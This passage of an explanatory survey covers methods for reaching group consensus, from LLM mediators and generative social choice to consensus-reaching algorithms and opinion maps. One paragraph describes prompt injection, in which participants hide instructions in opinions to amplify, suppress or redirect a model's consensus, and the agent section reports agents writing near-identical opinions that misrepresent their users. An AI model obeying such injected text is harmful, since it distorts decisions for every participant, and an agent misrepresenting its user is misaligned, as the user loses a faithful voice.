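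Whoever chooses the model and its instructions therefore has some control over the result. Chooi and colleagues accept that participants must find the source of the texts broadly acceptable. They suggest either using a model trained for neutrality or picking a participant at random each time and asking the model to write from that person's point of view.

The second suggestion can bring back majority rule. Suppose the model writes "close it to cars permanently" for all 60 people in group 1 and "keep it open" for all 40 in group 2. Group 1 can block a text if it prefers more than 40% of the texts to it, and it prefers 60% of them to "keep it open". Group 2 needs more than 60% but prefers only 40% to "close it to cars permanently", so it can't block either text. The majority's favourite is therefore the only text in the core. A minority gains from the guarantee only if the model also writes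 compromises. An organiser who uses this method should probably publish the instructions given to the model and a sample of its texts before anyone votes.

### Several texts instead of one

A single text may not be the right goal if people disagree about fundamentals. Generative social choice, the approach that Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced, instead produces a short list of new statements, each written for a different part of the population. The process relies on two kinds of question to a language model. One asks how a given person would rate a given text. The other asks for the text that would get the highest possible rating from the least satisfied member of some subgroup of a required size. For n people and k statements, the process goes as follows:

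1. Ask for a text that some n/k of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. Put the text on the list, and assign it to the n/k people with the highest predicted ratings for it.
3. Set those people aside and repeat until the list is full.

If the model answers perfectly, the list satisfies balanced justified representation, the guarantee from the previous section under which each statement stands for an equal share of the people. The guarantee covers every text that anyone could write, including those the model never produced. If it failed, there would be n/k people who would all rate some missing text at, say, 5 or more, but who each rate their assigned text below 5. When the first of them was assigned a text, all the others were still waiting, so the model would have found the missing text or an equally good one. Everyone assigned a text in that round would then have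 rated it at least 5, including that first person, which contradicts the assumption that they rated it below 5.

Real models predict people's opinions imperfectly. Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans about abortion policy in August 2024 and had GPT-4o predict their ratings of statements on a scale from 0 to 6. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 87% of the time.

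The researchers then generated five statements and showed them to 100 new people, matching 20 people to each statement to make the ratings as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For a list that GPT-4o wrote in response to a single request, the figure was 78. A group of 20 people with a shared complaint would have broken the guarantee, but the largest such group had five members for the first list and nine for the second. However, the researchers could look for complaints only among the ten statements people had rated, so neither list is proven to satisfy the guarantee.

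Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's 2025 follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, extends the guarantee to allow for errors. For example, suppose every predicted rating is within one point of the truth and the model's texts always attract at least 80% of the supporters that the best text would. A group can then have a valid complaint only if it is at least 1.25 times the usual size and its members rate their assigned statements more than two points too low. The follow-up also limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so an organiser can set a limit of 100 words without choosing how to divide them among statements.

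One test used comments by 41 people from a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The new method's list had an average rating of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a list from a single request to GPT-4o. But GPT-4o, given different instructions, also produced the ratings, so they are weak evidence of what the 41 people would have thought.

Fish and colleagues recommend a safeguard for important decisions. After the process produces a list, participants vote on it and on each other's statements. The organiser adopts the list only if these votes reveal no large enough group with a complaint. This check doesn't require anyone to trust the model, but participants must cast many more votes.

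### Summaries that under-represent unusual views

Many organisers will simply ask a language model to summarise what people wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had another 4,500 people judge summaries. They trained a small model on these judgments to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each person's opinion.

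For each of two questions, the researchers collected 1,000 more opinions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariff policy, the summaries represented people who answered yes less well, by up to 0.08. On an open question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The researchers also used an algorithm to find opinions with unusual content, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the rest. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was at most 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the result.

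The two methods picked out largely different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitant but fairly common opinions, while those with unusual arguments often didn't think of themselves as a minority. The models seem to underrepresent both groups. But the gaps are small, and the scoring model is crude, since its scores correlate with human judgments at only about 0.48. The study tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

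This result seems to conflict with the extra weight that the Habermas Machine gave minorities, but the tasks differ. The machine served groups of about five, and people in the minority could criticise a draft before it became final. People with unusual views don't get that chance when 1,000 opinions are summarised. An organiser could easily provide it by showing a draft to the people whose opinions it seems to represent worst.

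Participants may also try to manipulate the model. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the model in an apparently ordinary opinion. Such instructions can amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus. How well these attacks work depends on how opinion is divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. A vote on the finished text offers some protection, because participants can still reject it.

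### Agents that take part on people's behalf

Even with an AI mediator, people have to write, read and rank. Some researchers therefore let software agents do this for them. These agents are programs built on language models that can act without step-by-step instructions. Gudiño-Rosero trained models on the choices that visitors to the 2022 Brazilian election site made between pairs of proposals. The models predicted a person's other choices more accurately than assuming that people always back the proposals of the candidate on their side. In a second project, agents representing individual Swiss members of parliament deliberated to produce a position for their party.

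*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. It then regularly checks for new discussions and joins those where it has enough information. In each one, it writes an opinion for its user, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze rule to pick the current winner. Agents don't bargain with each other directly. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

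The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. On a scale where 1 means practically identical meaning, Low and colleagues measured an average similarity within discussions of 0.745 when agents wrote from stored information alone, and 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with more information about their users did not write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that the model's default tendencies were replacing that information.

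Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, and concluded that a text can be representative or specific enough to act on, but not both. The evidence for this is mixed. The study used two language models to judge whether each user would prefer a given text to a standard summary. For the most specific texts, one model predicted this preference in 26% of cases and the other in 87%. Because the models differed so much, it isn't clear that the specific texts were unrepresentative.

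Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only eight of 91 users with an agent hosted on the site had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Correcting the stored information affects only future discussions, so if an agent has misrepresented its user in 20 earlier ones, those opinions and rankings keep counting until the user finds and changes each one.

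## Moving opinions together in rounds

The Habermas Machine rewrites a text until a group can accept it. In another field of research, called large-scale group decision making, the options stay fixed and participants are asked to change their ratings instead. The field grew out of work on small panels of experts, who might rate sites for an earthquake shelter or ways to disinfect wastewater. If an organiser averages such ratings, some experts may feel that their views hardly counted. To avoid this, researchers use a consensus-reaching process, in which a moderator asks participants to move their ratings closer together in rounds until they reach a set level of agreement.

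### The standard process

Participants often compare options in pairs. For each pair they give a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means a clear preference for the first option, 0 a clear preference for the second, and 0.5 indifference. A typical process then has six steps:

1. Collect the ratings.
2. Cluster participants with similar ratings, using k-means or a variant in which a person can belong partly to several clusters.
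3. Give each cluster a weight.
4. Take the weighted average of the clusters' ratings as the collective opinion.
5. Measure the level of agreement.
6. If it is below a threshold, such as 0.85, advise the participants furthest from the collective opinion to raise or lower certain ratings, and start again. Stop after a maximum number of rounds.

Small panels can skip the second and third steps. The rest of the procedure has changed little, and *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) still calls this kind of repeated revision the standard view of how a group reaches consensus.

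### How much each cluster counts

Rodríguez, Labella and colleagues (2018), in *A large scale consensus reaching process managing group hesitation*, base a cluster's weight on its size and its cohesion:

relevance = (1 + s)^(β × c)

weight = relevance / sum of the relevances of all clusters

Here s is a size score that rises from 0 for small clusters to 1 for large ones, and c is the cohesion, also between 0 and 1. Cohesion is high if there is little distance between the highest and lowest ratings in the cluster. The analyst chooses β, and a higher value gives cohesion more influence. Their example has 80 participants in four clusters:

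| People in cluster | Share of participants | Size score | Cohesion | Weight (β = 1) | Weight (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 13.75% | 0.25 | 0.55 | 21.9% | 16.6% |
| 14 | 17.5% | 0.5 | 0.55 | 24.3% | 22.4% |
| 23 | 28.75% | 1 | 0.49 | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| 32 | 40% | 1 | 0.45 | 26.5% | 29.2% |

For the first cluster with β = 1, the relevance is 1.25^0.55, or about 1.13. The four relevances add up to 5.15, so its weight is 1.13/5.15, or 21.9%.

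The cluster of 23 outweighs the cluster of 32 because both have the maximum size score and the smaller one is more cohesive. With β = 1, each person in the smallest cluster also has about 2.4 times as much influence as each person in the largest. This may be acceptable if the clusters represent different kinds of expertise, but in a public consultation the 32 people would have good reason to object.

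Cohesion is a questionable reason for giving people more influence. Members of a cluster may give nearly identical answers because they all know the subject well, or because they copied each other. Since the formula uses the highest and lowest ratings, one member's unusual rating can also reduce the influence of the whole cluster.

Other methods map which participants trust each other and give more weight to those with many trust links. *Multi-round Dynamic Group Decision Making Method On 2-Dimension Uncertain Linguistic Variables* (2023) instead makes each expert's weight inversely proportional to their distance from the group's opinion. If three experts are at distances 1, 1 and 4, their weights are 44%, 44% and 11%. The stated purpose is to increase consensus, but the formula only moves the collective opinion away from the dissenter, without giving them any new reason to agree with it.

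### Measuring agreement

A common formula, given by Shen, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *Consensus methods with Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining game*, compares each cluster's average rating r with the collective opinion g:

consensus level of a cluster = 1 − |r − g|

The consensus level of the group is the average over all clusters.

Suppose the four clusters in the table compare a cycle lane with a permanent closure of the riverside road, and their average ratings are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. With the weights for β = 1, the collective opinion is 0.54. The clusters' consensus levels are 0.66, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.74, which gives a group level of 0.825. This is below 0.85, so the moderator advises the 11 people in the first cluster, who are furthest from the collective opinion, to raise their ratings. If they move from 0.2 to 0.4, the group level rises to 0.875 and the process ends, although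 they still prefer the closure and the 32 people at 0.8 still prefer the cycle lane.

A threshold of 0.85 is less strict than it sounds. Two clusters with equal weights and completely opposite ratings of 0 and 1 already have a group level of 0.5. The group level reaches 0.85 when their ratings are 0.35 and 0.65, even though they still disagree about which option is better.

Rodríguez and colleagues try to reduce the number of requests by adapting them to the level of agreement. When agreement is below 0.7, everyone in the furthest clusters receives advice, and above 0.7 only the individuals who differ most receive it. In their case study, 50 students must agree on a programming language for their practical classes. Agreement in the first round is 0.64, so the advice goes to whole clusters.

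### Minimum-cost consensus

Rounds of advice take time, and Rodríguez, Labella and Dutta (2021) warn that asking reluctant experts for too many changes can lead to deadlock. Ben-Arieh and Easton (2007), in *Multi-criteria group consensus under linear cost opinion elasticity*, introduced a way to calculate the cheapest route to agreement. Each participant i has an original opinion oᵢ and a cost cᵢ for every point by which it changes. The analyst looks for new opinions xᵢ and a collective value g that minimise

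c₁ × |x₁ − o₁| + c₂ × |x₂ − o₂| + …

while every new opinion is within a set distance of g. In this model, according to Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2011) in *Minimum-cost consensus models under aggregation operators*, g is the midpoint between the highest and lowest new opinions.

Suppose four people have opinions of 0, 3, 6 and 10, and everyone must end within 2 of the collective value. The table shows how far each person has to move.

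| Collective value | Person at 0 | Person at 3 | Person at 6 | Person at 10 | Total movement | Cost if the person at 10 costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With equal costs, the least total movement is 6, and any collective value from 4 to 5 achieves it. If moving the person at 10 costs three times as much per point, the total cost is lowest, at 9, when the collective value is 8. That person then keeps their opinion, and the people at 0 and 3 both move to 6.

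People who are harder to persuade therefore have more influence on the collective value. In this example, the person at 10 gains this influence once they cost more than twice as much to move as the others, because raising the collective value from 5 to 6 saves that person one point of movement but requires an extra point from each of two other people. Zhang and colleagues extend the model to other ways of calculating the collective value. If it has to be the mean of the new opinions, the person at 10 gains this influence only if they cost more than three times as much to move.

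Participants who report their own costs have a reason to exaggerate, as they do when a group averages their ratings. If everyone triples their reported cost, the best collective value is still anywhere from 4 to 5. The analyst could instead estimate costs from how little people moved in earlier rounds, but that would reward them for refusing to move.

Minimising the total can also put most of the burden on a few people. *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) compares this with minimising the largest move any one person has to make. In the example with equal costs, a collective value of 4 requires moves of 2 and 4, while a value of 5 requires two moves of 3, so the second method picks 5. If the second method ignores costs, nobody gains by claiming to be stubborn, but people can still shift the result by exaggerating their opinions. If the person at 10 reports 14, the collective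 value rises from 5 to 7.

*OWA Operators in Large-Scale Group Decision-Making* (García-Zamora, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an organiser can use the results: feedback and automatic changes. With feedback, participants receive advice and may reject it. With automatic changes, which minimum-cost models normally use, software adjusts participants' ratings without asking them. In the example, the rating of 0 would count as a 6 in the final calculation, even if the person who gave it had not changed their mind.

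### A large group of twenty

Despite the field's name, most of its tests involve small groups. *Large-Scale Group Decision Making* (García-Zamora, Labella and colleagues, 2022) critically reviews 87 of the 241 papers found in an April 2021 search. The usual definition of a large group was 20 or more participants, and most papers tested their methods on 20 to 50 people. Examples include 25 people choosing earthquake shelters, 20 choosing a method for treating wastewater and 52 working on access to financial services. The median Polis conversation in Gelauff's collection had 332 participants.

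García-Zamora and colleagues could not find a clear origin for the 20-person threshold. The oldest paper in their review, from 2011, counted 10 to 20 people as a large group, apparently because it is hard to get 20 experts into one room. They point out that a researcher can turn an ordinary method for 19 people into a "large-scale" one by adding a participant. They propose labelling each method with the number of people it has been shown to work for, so that nobody mistakes a method for 50 people for one that works for 5,000.

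They also criticise the quality of the evidence. Researchers have invented many formats for expressing preferences, but the review found no study comparing how well these formats work in large groups. Researchers usually choose measures that favour their own method, and there is no shared collection of methods for others to test. Most of the papers propose an abstract method and apply it to an artificial example, which is an especially serious weakness in a field meant to help with practical decisions.

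García-Zamora and colleagues propose a more debatable remedy. They think human moderators and repeated discussion are impractical with thousands of people, so they want automatic algorithms that need neither discussion rounds nor participants' approval for changes to their opinions. Consensus would then mean a solution that harms each person as little as possible.

This would solve the problem of scale, but it would remove the main advantage of a consensus-reaching process, which is that participants themselves come to accept the result. The process would become another rule for combining ratings, like the mean or the median. An organiser should judge it by the same standards, including whether people can gain by misreporting and whether it ignores large minorities.

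### Work since the review

Shen and colleagues respond directly to the review with methods intended for thousands of participants. In groups that large, most people don't know each other, so a map of who trusts whom has few links. Their method first finds groups in this sparse network, then uses the links to guide clustering by opinion.

They also treat who should move as a bargaining problem. Suppose two clusters would have to move 5 and 4 points if each acted alone, but only 6 points in total if they cooperated. Cooperation saves 3 points, which Nash bargaining splits equally in this simple case, so the clusters move 3.5 and 2.5 points. Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, the other rule they use, divides the saving in proportion to the most that each cluster could save. Both rules distribute the burden more deliberately than minimising the total does. Shen and colleagues also find that some participants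 can reach consensus with a smaller burden by acting independently.

*OWA Operators in Large-Scale Group Decision-Making* makes some minimum-cost models faster to compute. These models use ordered weighted averages, which sort the ratings and then give each position a weight. Putting half the weight on the highest rating and half on the lowest produces Ben-Arieh and Easton's midpoint. The study compares weights for groups of different sizes and degrees of polarization.

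Clusters can also overlap. In *Dynamic clustering-based consensus model for large-scale group decision-making considering overlapping communities*, Hua, Gou and Martínez (2025) let people belong to several communities in a social network. A resident who cycles and also owns a shop on the riverside road might belong to two. The method uses such people as bridges when it gives advice, and updates the clusters and their weights after each round. Hua and colleagues tested it on an existing dataset, Film Trust, and in simulations. These tests can show that the calculations work, but not whether real people would follow the advice.

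Language models make it possible to start from what participants write instead of from numbers. In *Modelling Large-Scale Group Decision-Making Through Grouping with Large Language Models*, González-Quesada, Trillo and colleagues (2025) use a model to score each person's text for clarity and trust. They then cluster people by these scores and weight each cluster by its cohesion and the quality of its communication. They suggest that this leads to fairer and more balanced decisions. That seems doubtful for a public consultation, since it would give more influence to people who write well, and residents who struggle with the language have as much at stake in the road as other residents.

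*Finding Common Ground* (2025) gives language models the narrower task of detecting agreement in decision conferences, which are structured meetings where an impartial facilitator helps a group commit to a course of action. This is less likely to distort the outcome, because the facilitator can ask the group whether the model is right.

### Participants who refuse to move

Some participants ignore the advice or move in the opposite direction. The usual response is to reduce their influence. Palomares, Martínez and Herrera (2014) argue in *A Consensus Model to Detect and Manage Noncooperative Behaviors* that this is necessary because a coordinated group can otherwise bias the collective opinion and prevent everyone else from reaching agreement.

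Their software looks for clusters that keep similar members from one round to the next and get no closer to the collective opinion. It penalises such a cluster if its members are drawing closer together, or if fewer people are gathering around the collective opinion. Once the group is close to agreement, the software also penalises individuals who don't clearly belong to any cluster if they are further than average from the collective opinion or are moving away from it. The penalty grows with distance, and the person furthest away is given zero weight.

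Palomares and colleagues simulated a commission of 50 experts that had to decide what to do about a discovery of fossil fuels in the Spanish province of Jaén. They set the threshold at 0.85 and allowed at most ten rounds.

| Treatment of uncooperative participants | Rounds | Final consensus level |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 0.744 |
| Less weight in the collective opinion | 10 | 0.802 |
| Less weight in the collective opinion and in the measure of agreement | 6 | 0.857 |

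The group reached the threshold only when dissenters also counted for less in the measure of agreement. Part of this improvement may come from the reweighting alone. The model compares every pair of participants, and a pair's similarity is 1 minus the difference between their ratings. Suppose four people give a rating of 0.8 and one gives 0.2. Six of the ten pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0.4, so the consensus level, which is the average, is 0.76. If the dissenter's weight falls to 0, their four pairs drop out and the level rises to 1, although nobody has changed their rating.

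The rules can also penalise people who cooperate. Someone who belongs to no cluster can move towards the group in every round and still lose influence for being further away than average. People who stay where they are can appear to be moving away, because the collective opinion shifts when others move or when their own weight falls. The results also depend on the number of clusters. Four clusters worked well for the four options in the simulation. With too many, the software penalised nearly everyone, and agreement improved no more than it did without penalties.

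Minimum-cost consensus rewards stubborn participants and these penalties punish them, in both cases regardless of why they won't move. A stubborn participant may be trying to sabotage the process, but may also know something the others don't, or have more to lose. Some researchers have tried to protect participants who have good reasons not to move. Of the ten main consensus models listed by García-Zamora and colleagues, four manage uncooperative behaviour, but only two take minority opinions into account.

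### Real agreement or pressure to conform

A participant who changes a rating after receiving advice may have been persuaded by it, or may simply want the process to end. Palomares and colleagues acknowledge that groups have sometimes reached total agreement through intimidation, and they prefer a threshold below 1 partly for this reason. A lower threshold reduces how far people have to move, but the group still can't tell why they moved.

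A model in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012) makes the difference clear. Each person has an inner opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion, which is a compromise between the inner opinion and what others express. For two people, this can take the form

expressed opinion = (own inner opinion + w × other's expressed opinion) / (1 + w)

where w is the strength of social influence. Suppose the inner opinions are 0 and 10. With w = 1, the two people express opinions of about 3.3 and 6.7. With w = 2, they express 4 and 6. On a scale from 0 to 1, these last opinions have a consensus level of 0.9, high enough to end a typical process. Their inner opinions are still as far apart as possible, with a level of 0.5. An organiser who sees only the ratings can't distinguish this case from one in which both people have really changed their minds.

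One way to find out whether participants agree with a group's decision is to ask them. *Group Decision-Making System with Sentiment Analysis of Discussion Chat* (2025) notes that the usual measures compare ratings with each other and don't assess whether anyone is satisfied with the final decision. It proposes a measure based on how much participants agree with the outcome and how confident they are in that agreement, and it also analyses the tone of their discussion. People may conform when they answer these questions too, so the organiser should probably ask them in private.

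Groups that practise consensus in their daily work often define it more strictly. Seeds for Change's *Consensus Decision Making*, a guide for such groups, rules out any decision against the will of an individual or a minority, and lets people block a proposal if their significant concerns remain unresolved. A numerical threshold doesn't protect them in this way, since a group can reach it while a few people remain strongly opposed. In a group of thousands, however, giving every individual a veto would make most decisions impossible. The previous section's proportional veto core is a compromise between a numerical threshold and individual vetoes.

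An organiser can also respond to disagreement by changing the options. In *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (2025), if a group doesn't reach consensus, the facilitator modifies the options and asks for everyone's preferences again. For the riverside road, the council could add a plan to close it only on summer weekends, instead of advising 40 residents to weaken their preference for an open road.

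## What is lost as a summary gets simpler

Most of the methods described so far have a setting that controls how simple the result is. An organiser can describe a group with one representative ranking or five, draw a map with one axis or two, report two opinion groups or four, and list three statements or ten. A simpler summary is easier to read but matches the participants' views less closely. Researchers have measured this loss for several of these settings.

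### Adding representative rankings

The k-Kemeny distance is the total swap distance from each participant's ranking to the nearest of k representative rankings, with those k rankings chosen to make the total as small as possible. Dividing it by the number of participants gives the average error per person. The table shows this error for three groups of six people who rank three options.

| Group | 1 ranking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
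|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hold a-b-c, three c-b-a | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two each hold a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each holds a different ranking | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

With one ranking, a group with two camps, a group with three and a group with none look similar. A second ranking describes the two-camp group perfectly but leaves the same error for the other two groups, which can be told apart only with a third ranking. If the error falls steeply and then levels off, the number of rankings at that point suggests how many camps there are. A long, slow decline suggests a wide spread of views.

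A summary's error always reaches zero once it has a representative for every distinct ranking. A small sample may contain fewer distinct rankings than the population it came from, so it can look simpler.

The curve can also distinguish populations that a single index cannot. Suppose eight options and all the participants have positions on a line, and everyone prefers closer options. The 28 midpoints between pairs of options cut the line into 29 stretches, and people in the same stretch have the same ranking. Crossing a midpoint swaps one pair of options in the ranking, so the swap distance between two people is the number of midpoints between them. If all 29 rankings are equally common, the average error halves each time the number of representative rankings doubles, from 7.2 with one to 3.6 with two, 1.8 with four and 0.9 with eight.

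| Population with eight options | One ranking | Two rankings | Polarization index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal and opposite camps | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly spread along a line | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| All 40,320 rankings equally common | 14 | 10.8 | 0.23 |

The last row follows from the index of 0.232 that Faliszewski and colleagues reported in 2023. The polarization index depends only on the drop from one ranking to two, so it is almost the same for the last two populations. Yet two rankings describe people on a line fairly well and the fully mixed population badly.

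In their 2025 work on structured preferences, Faliszewski and colleagues computed such curves for nine families of rankings, with eight options and up to eight representatives. They call one family more diverse than another if its error is at least as high for every number of representatives. The number of different rankings in a family predicted its diversity poorly. Single-peaked preferences came near the bottom of the order, although they allow 128 rankings, the same number as the most diverse family.

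In the caterpillar group-separable family, each participant goes through the options in the same order and puts each one at the top or bottom of the places still free, so everyone ranks the first option either first or last. These rankings are harder to summarise than those of people who rank options by distance on a flat map, although a map with eight options allows up to 351 rankings, because the caterpillar rankings are further apart. Some are at the maximum distance of 28 from the best single representative, which an average error doesn't show.

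Which of two populations is harder to summarise can depend on how long the summary may be. In one population, all 128 single-peaked rankings are equally likely. In another, preferences are also single-peaked, but every option is equally likely to be a person's favourite, so a quarter of the people favour one of the two options at the ends of the line. Their error curves cross, because the second population has the higher error with one representative and the first has the higher error with two or more.

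### Two groups or three in a Scottish ward

Real ballots rarely produce such tidy curves. In *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting*, Duchin and Tapp (2026) looked for groups in 1,070 Scottish local elections, where voters rank as many candidates as they like. They extended the swap distance to incomplete ballots by counting half a point for each pair of candidates that is ranked on one ballot and tied on the other.

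In the Pentland Hills ward of Edinburgh in 2017, 11,315 people cast 1,238 different ballots for seven candidates. The most common ballot, cast by 1,342 voters, listed the two Conservatives in alphabetical order and nobody else. That order may reflect the layout of the ballot paper more than a preference between the two, so some of the detail a short summary removes is probably noise.

The silhouette score, which Polis also uses to choose the number of groups, was highest for two groups. One centred on the Conservative ballot and the other on a ballot that began with the two Scottish National Party candidates. Dividing the voters into three groups added one centred on a ballot for the Liberal Democrat and then the Labour candidate. The three groups closely matched the parties of voters' first choices, although the algorithm had no information about party. This division also scored well, though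 not quite as well as two groups. A council that chose the division with the highest score would have missed the third group, which makes political sense.

The silhouette score can also fail to clearly favour the correct number of groups, even when that number is known. Duchin and Tapp generated artificial elections from three centres, and when the ballots were noisy, two and three groups scored about equally well.

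The summary also depends on how the distance between ballots is measured. Besides swap distance, Duchin and Tapp used a measure that adds up how many places each candidate moves between two ballots and halves the total. The two measures picked the same single representative ballot in 74.6% of the elections, and the same pair in 73.5%. In the other quarter or so, the summary changed, although the groups of voters behind it were often much the same.

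### A benchmark for short lists of statements

Length is a natural measure of how simple a list of statements is. Hafid and colleagues compared several selection rules on lists of different lengths. Their data came from Remesh, a platform where people write short answers to a question and vote on a few of each other's. Representative samples of the American public answered six questions about the right to protest. Each question had 105 to 307 participants and about as many statements.

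The researchers tested the following rules:

- **Total approval** takes the statements with the most approvals.
- **Bridging** ranks each statement by its lowest approval rate in any of five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative, which participants had chosen for themselves.
- **Diversity** picks statements whose voting patterns leave no other statement far from the list.
- **Representation** covers approximate versions of justified representation and its balanced form, plus a new version of the balanced form that also avoids near-duplicates.

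The lists were judged on five measures. The first two are the share of people who approve nothing on the list, overall and in the median political group. Consensus is the approval rate of the list's best bridging statement in the group that approves of it least. The distance between two statements is the share of people who vote differently on them, and the coverage gap is the largest distance from any omitted statement to the nearest one on the list. Redundancy is the share of the list's places taken up by near-duplicates.

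The riverside road shows how these measures work. Here, two statements count as near-duplicates if at most 10% of residents vote differently on them.

| List | Total approvals | Residents with nothing on the list | Consensus | Coverage gap | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, E, A | 184 | 34 | 15% | 0.91 | 2/3 |
| B, D, A | 163 | 0 | 15% | 0.42–0.49 | 1/3 |
| A, C, D | 157 | 0 | 55% | 0.09 | 0 |

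The list B, E, A has a coverage gap of 0.91 because 91 of the 100 residents vote differently on D ("keep it open on weekdays") and on B ("close it at weekends"), the statement on the list closest to D. For B, D, A, the exact gap depends on how many residents approve both B and C. The list A, C, D is best on every measure except total approvals.

No rule did that well on the Remesh data. On the two controversial questions, where five random statements left more than 20% of people with nothing they approved, the results were:

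| Rule | People without a statement | Consensus | Coverage of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | No better than random choice, sometimes worse | Moderate | Worst at most lengths |
| Bridging | Better than total approval | Highest | Fairly good on short lists |
| Diversity | Good on medium-length lists | Not its aim | Usually best |
| Representation | Fewest on lists of two or three | Similar to total approval | Fairly good on short lists |

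Bridging and diversity each scored highest on the measure they are designed to maximise, so those results are not informative. Guaranteeing representation reduced consensus only slightly compared with total approval, and the version that avoids near-duplicates offered the best compromise on very short lists. On the four easier questions, almost any list represented nearly everyone.

The advantage of the representation rules shrank on longer lists, perhaps partly because of how Hafid and colleagues built them. Their rules choose statements that each have at least n/k supporters not yet represented, where n is the number of participants and k the number of places on the list. When no such statement remains, the rules fill the other places at random. The greedy method from the section on short lists might do better, because it would keep choosing the statement that covers the most new people.

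The researchers repeated the test on 174 groups of five from the British citizens' assembly that had used the Habermas Machine. Total approval did best when the list had one place. They call this result unexpected, but random filling seems to explain it too. With k = 1, a statement needs the support of all n participants, and if none has it, the representation rules choose at random. Total approval still picks the statement that covers the most people.

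The British data are still a useful check because every participant voted on every statement in their group. On Remesh, a model predicted the missing votes, and the researchers counted any predicted chance of approval above 50% as a yes. The main findings held in both datasets, but the researchers could not test bridging on the British data because the public version does not include political groups.

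The test covered only two controversial questions, which is a small basis for general conclusions. The redundancy results are hard to interpret because, under the paper's threshold, two statements would count as near-duplicates even if 80% of people voted differently on them. The test also used votes that people had already cast, so it can't show how participants would react to the lists, or whether a discussion that started from a more representative list would go better.

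### What one viewpoint axis misses

Community Notes places every rater and note on a single axis. X says in its documentation that it uses only one to avoid overfitting, and that it expects to add more as the data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one axis is enough. They hid 2% of the ratings, refitted the basic model with zero to three axes, and measured how well each version predicted the hidden ratings. Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful".

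| Number of axes | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second axis brings about a quarter as much improvement as the first, and the third brings almost none. As with representative rankings, the point where the curve flattens suggests how much detail is worth keeping.

Predicting hidden ratings is a better test of an axis than measuring how much variation it accounts for. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, a second axis still accounted for half of the fitted variation but did not improve the predictions. Organisers could test opinion maps the same way, by hiding some votes and checking how well the map predicts them.

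The second axis seems to capture a viewpoint that people carry from one topic to another, rather than just what notes are about. The researchers estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people rated notes on those two topics. Raters' positions on the second axis improved these predictions more than their positions on the first.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. They inferred the second label from the topics at the ends of the axis, since they had no direct measure of trust. Part of that axis may reflect differences between countries or languages.

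Suppose half the raters on each political side trust institutions and half do not. Everyone who trusts institutions rates a certain note helpful, and nobody else does. On a left–right axis, the note has 50% support on both sides, like a mediocre note that people rate by tossing a coin. A second axis, for trust in institutions, would show that those who trust institutions support the note and the others reject it.

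Such notes rarely appear on X. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of the fifth with the least disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of the fifth with the most. Adding a second axis to the model is unlikely to change this. X publishes a note if its intercept, the part of its support that viewpoint doesn't explain, is high enough, and the most divided notes have low intercepts in both models. Across all notes that barely divided left from right, the average intercept fell from 0.79 in the least divided fifth to 0.58 in the most divided fifth with one axis, and from 0.80 to 0.56 with two.

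The single axis does not show the reason for the low score. X would need to know that reason to decide whether a note must bridge both divides or only one. Requiring both would be stricter than the current rule, while requiring only one would let through notes that one side of a real conflict rejects.

### Merging similar participants

A summary can also keep the form of the original data but reduce the number of people in it. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (Cissé and Mouhoub, 2026) treats ratings as a network that links each participant to each option they rated. Its method, AURORA, repeatedly merges two participants with similar ratings into one node. The node's rating of an option is the average from the members who rated it.

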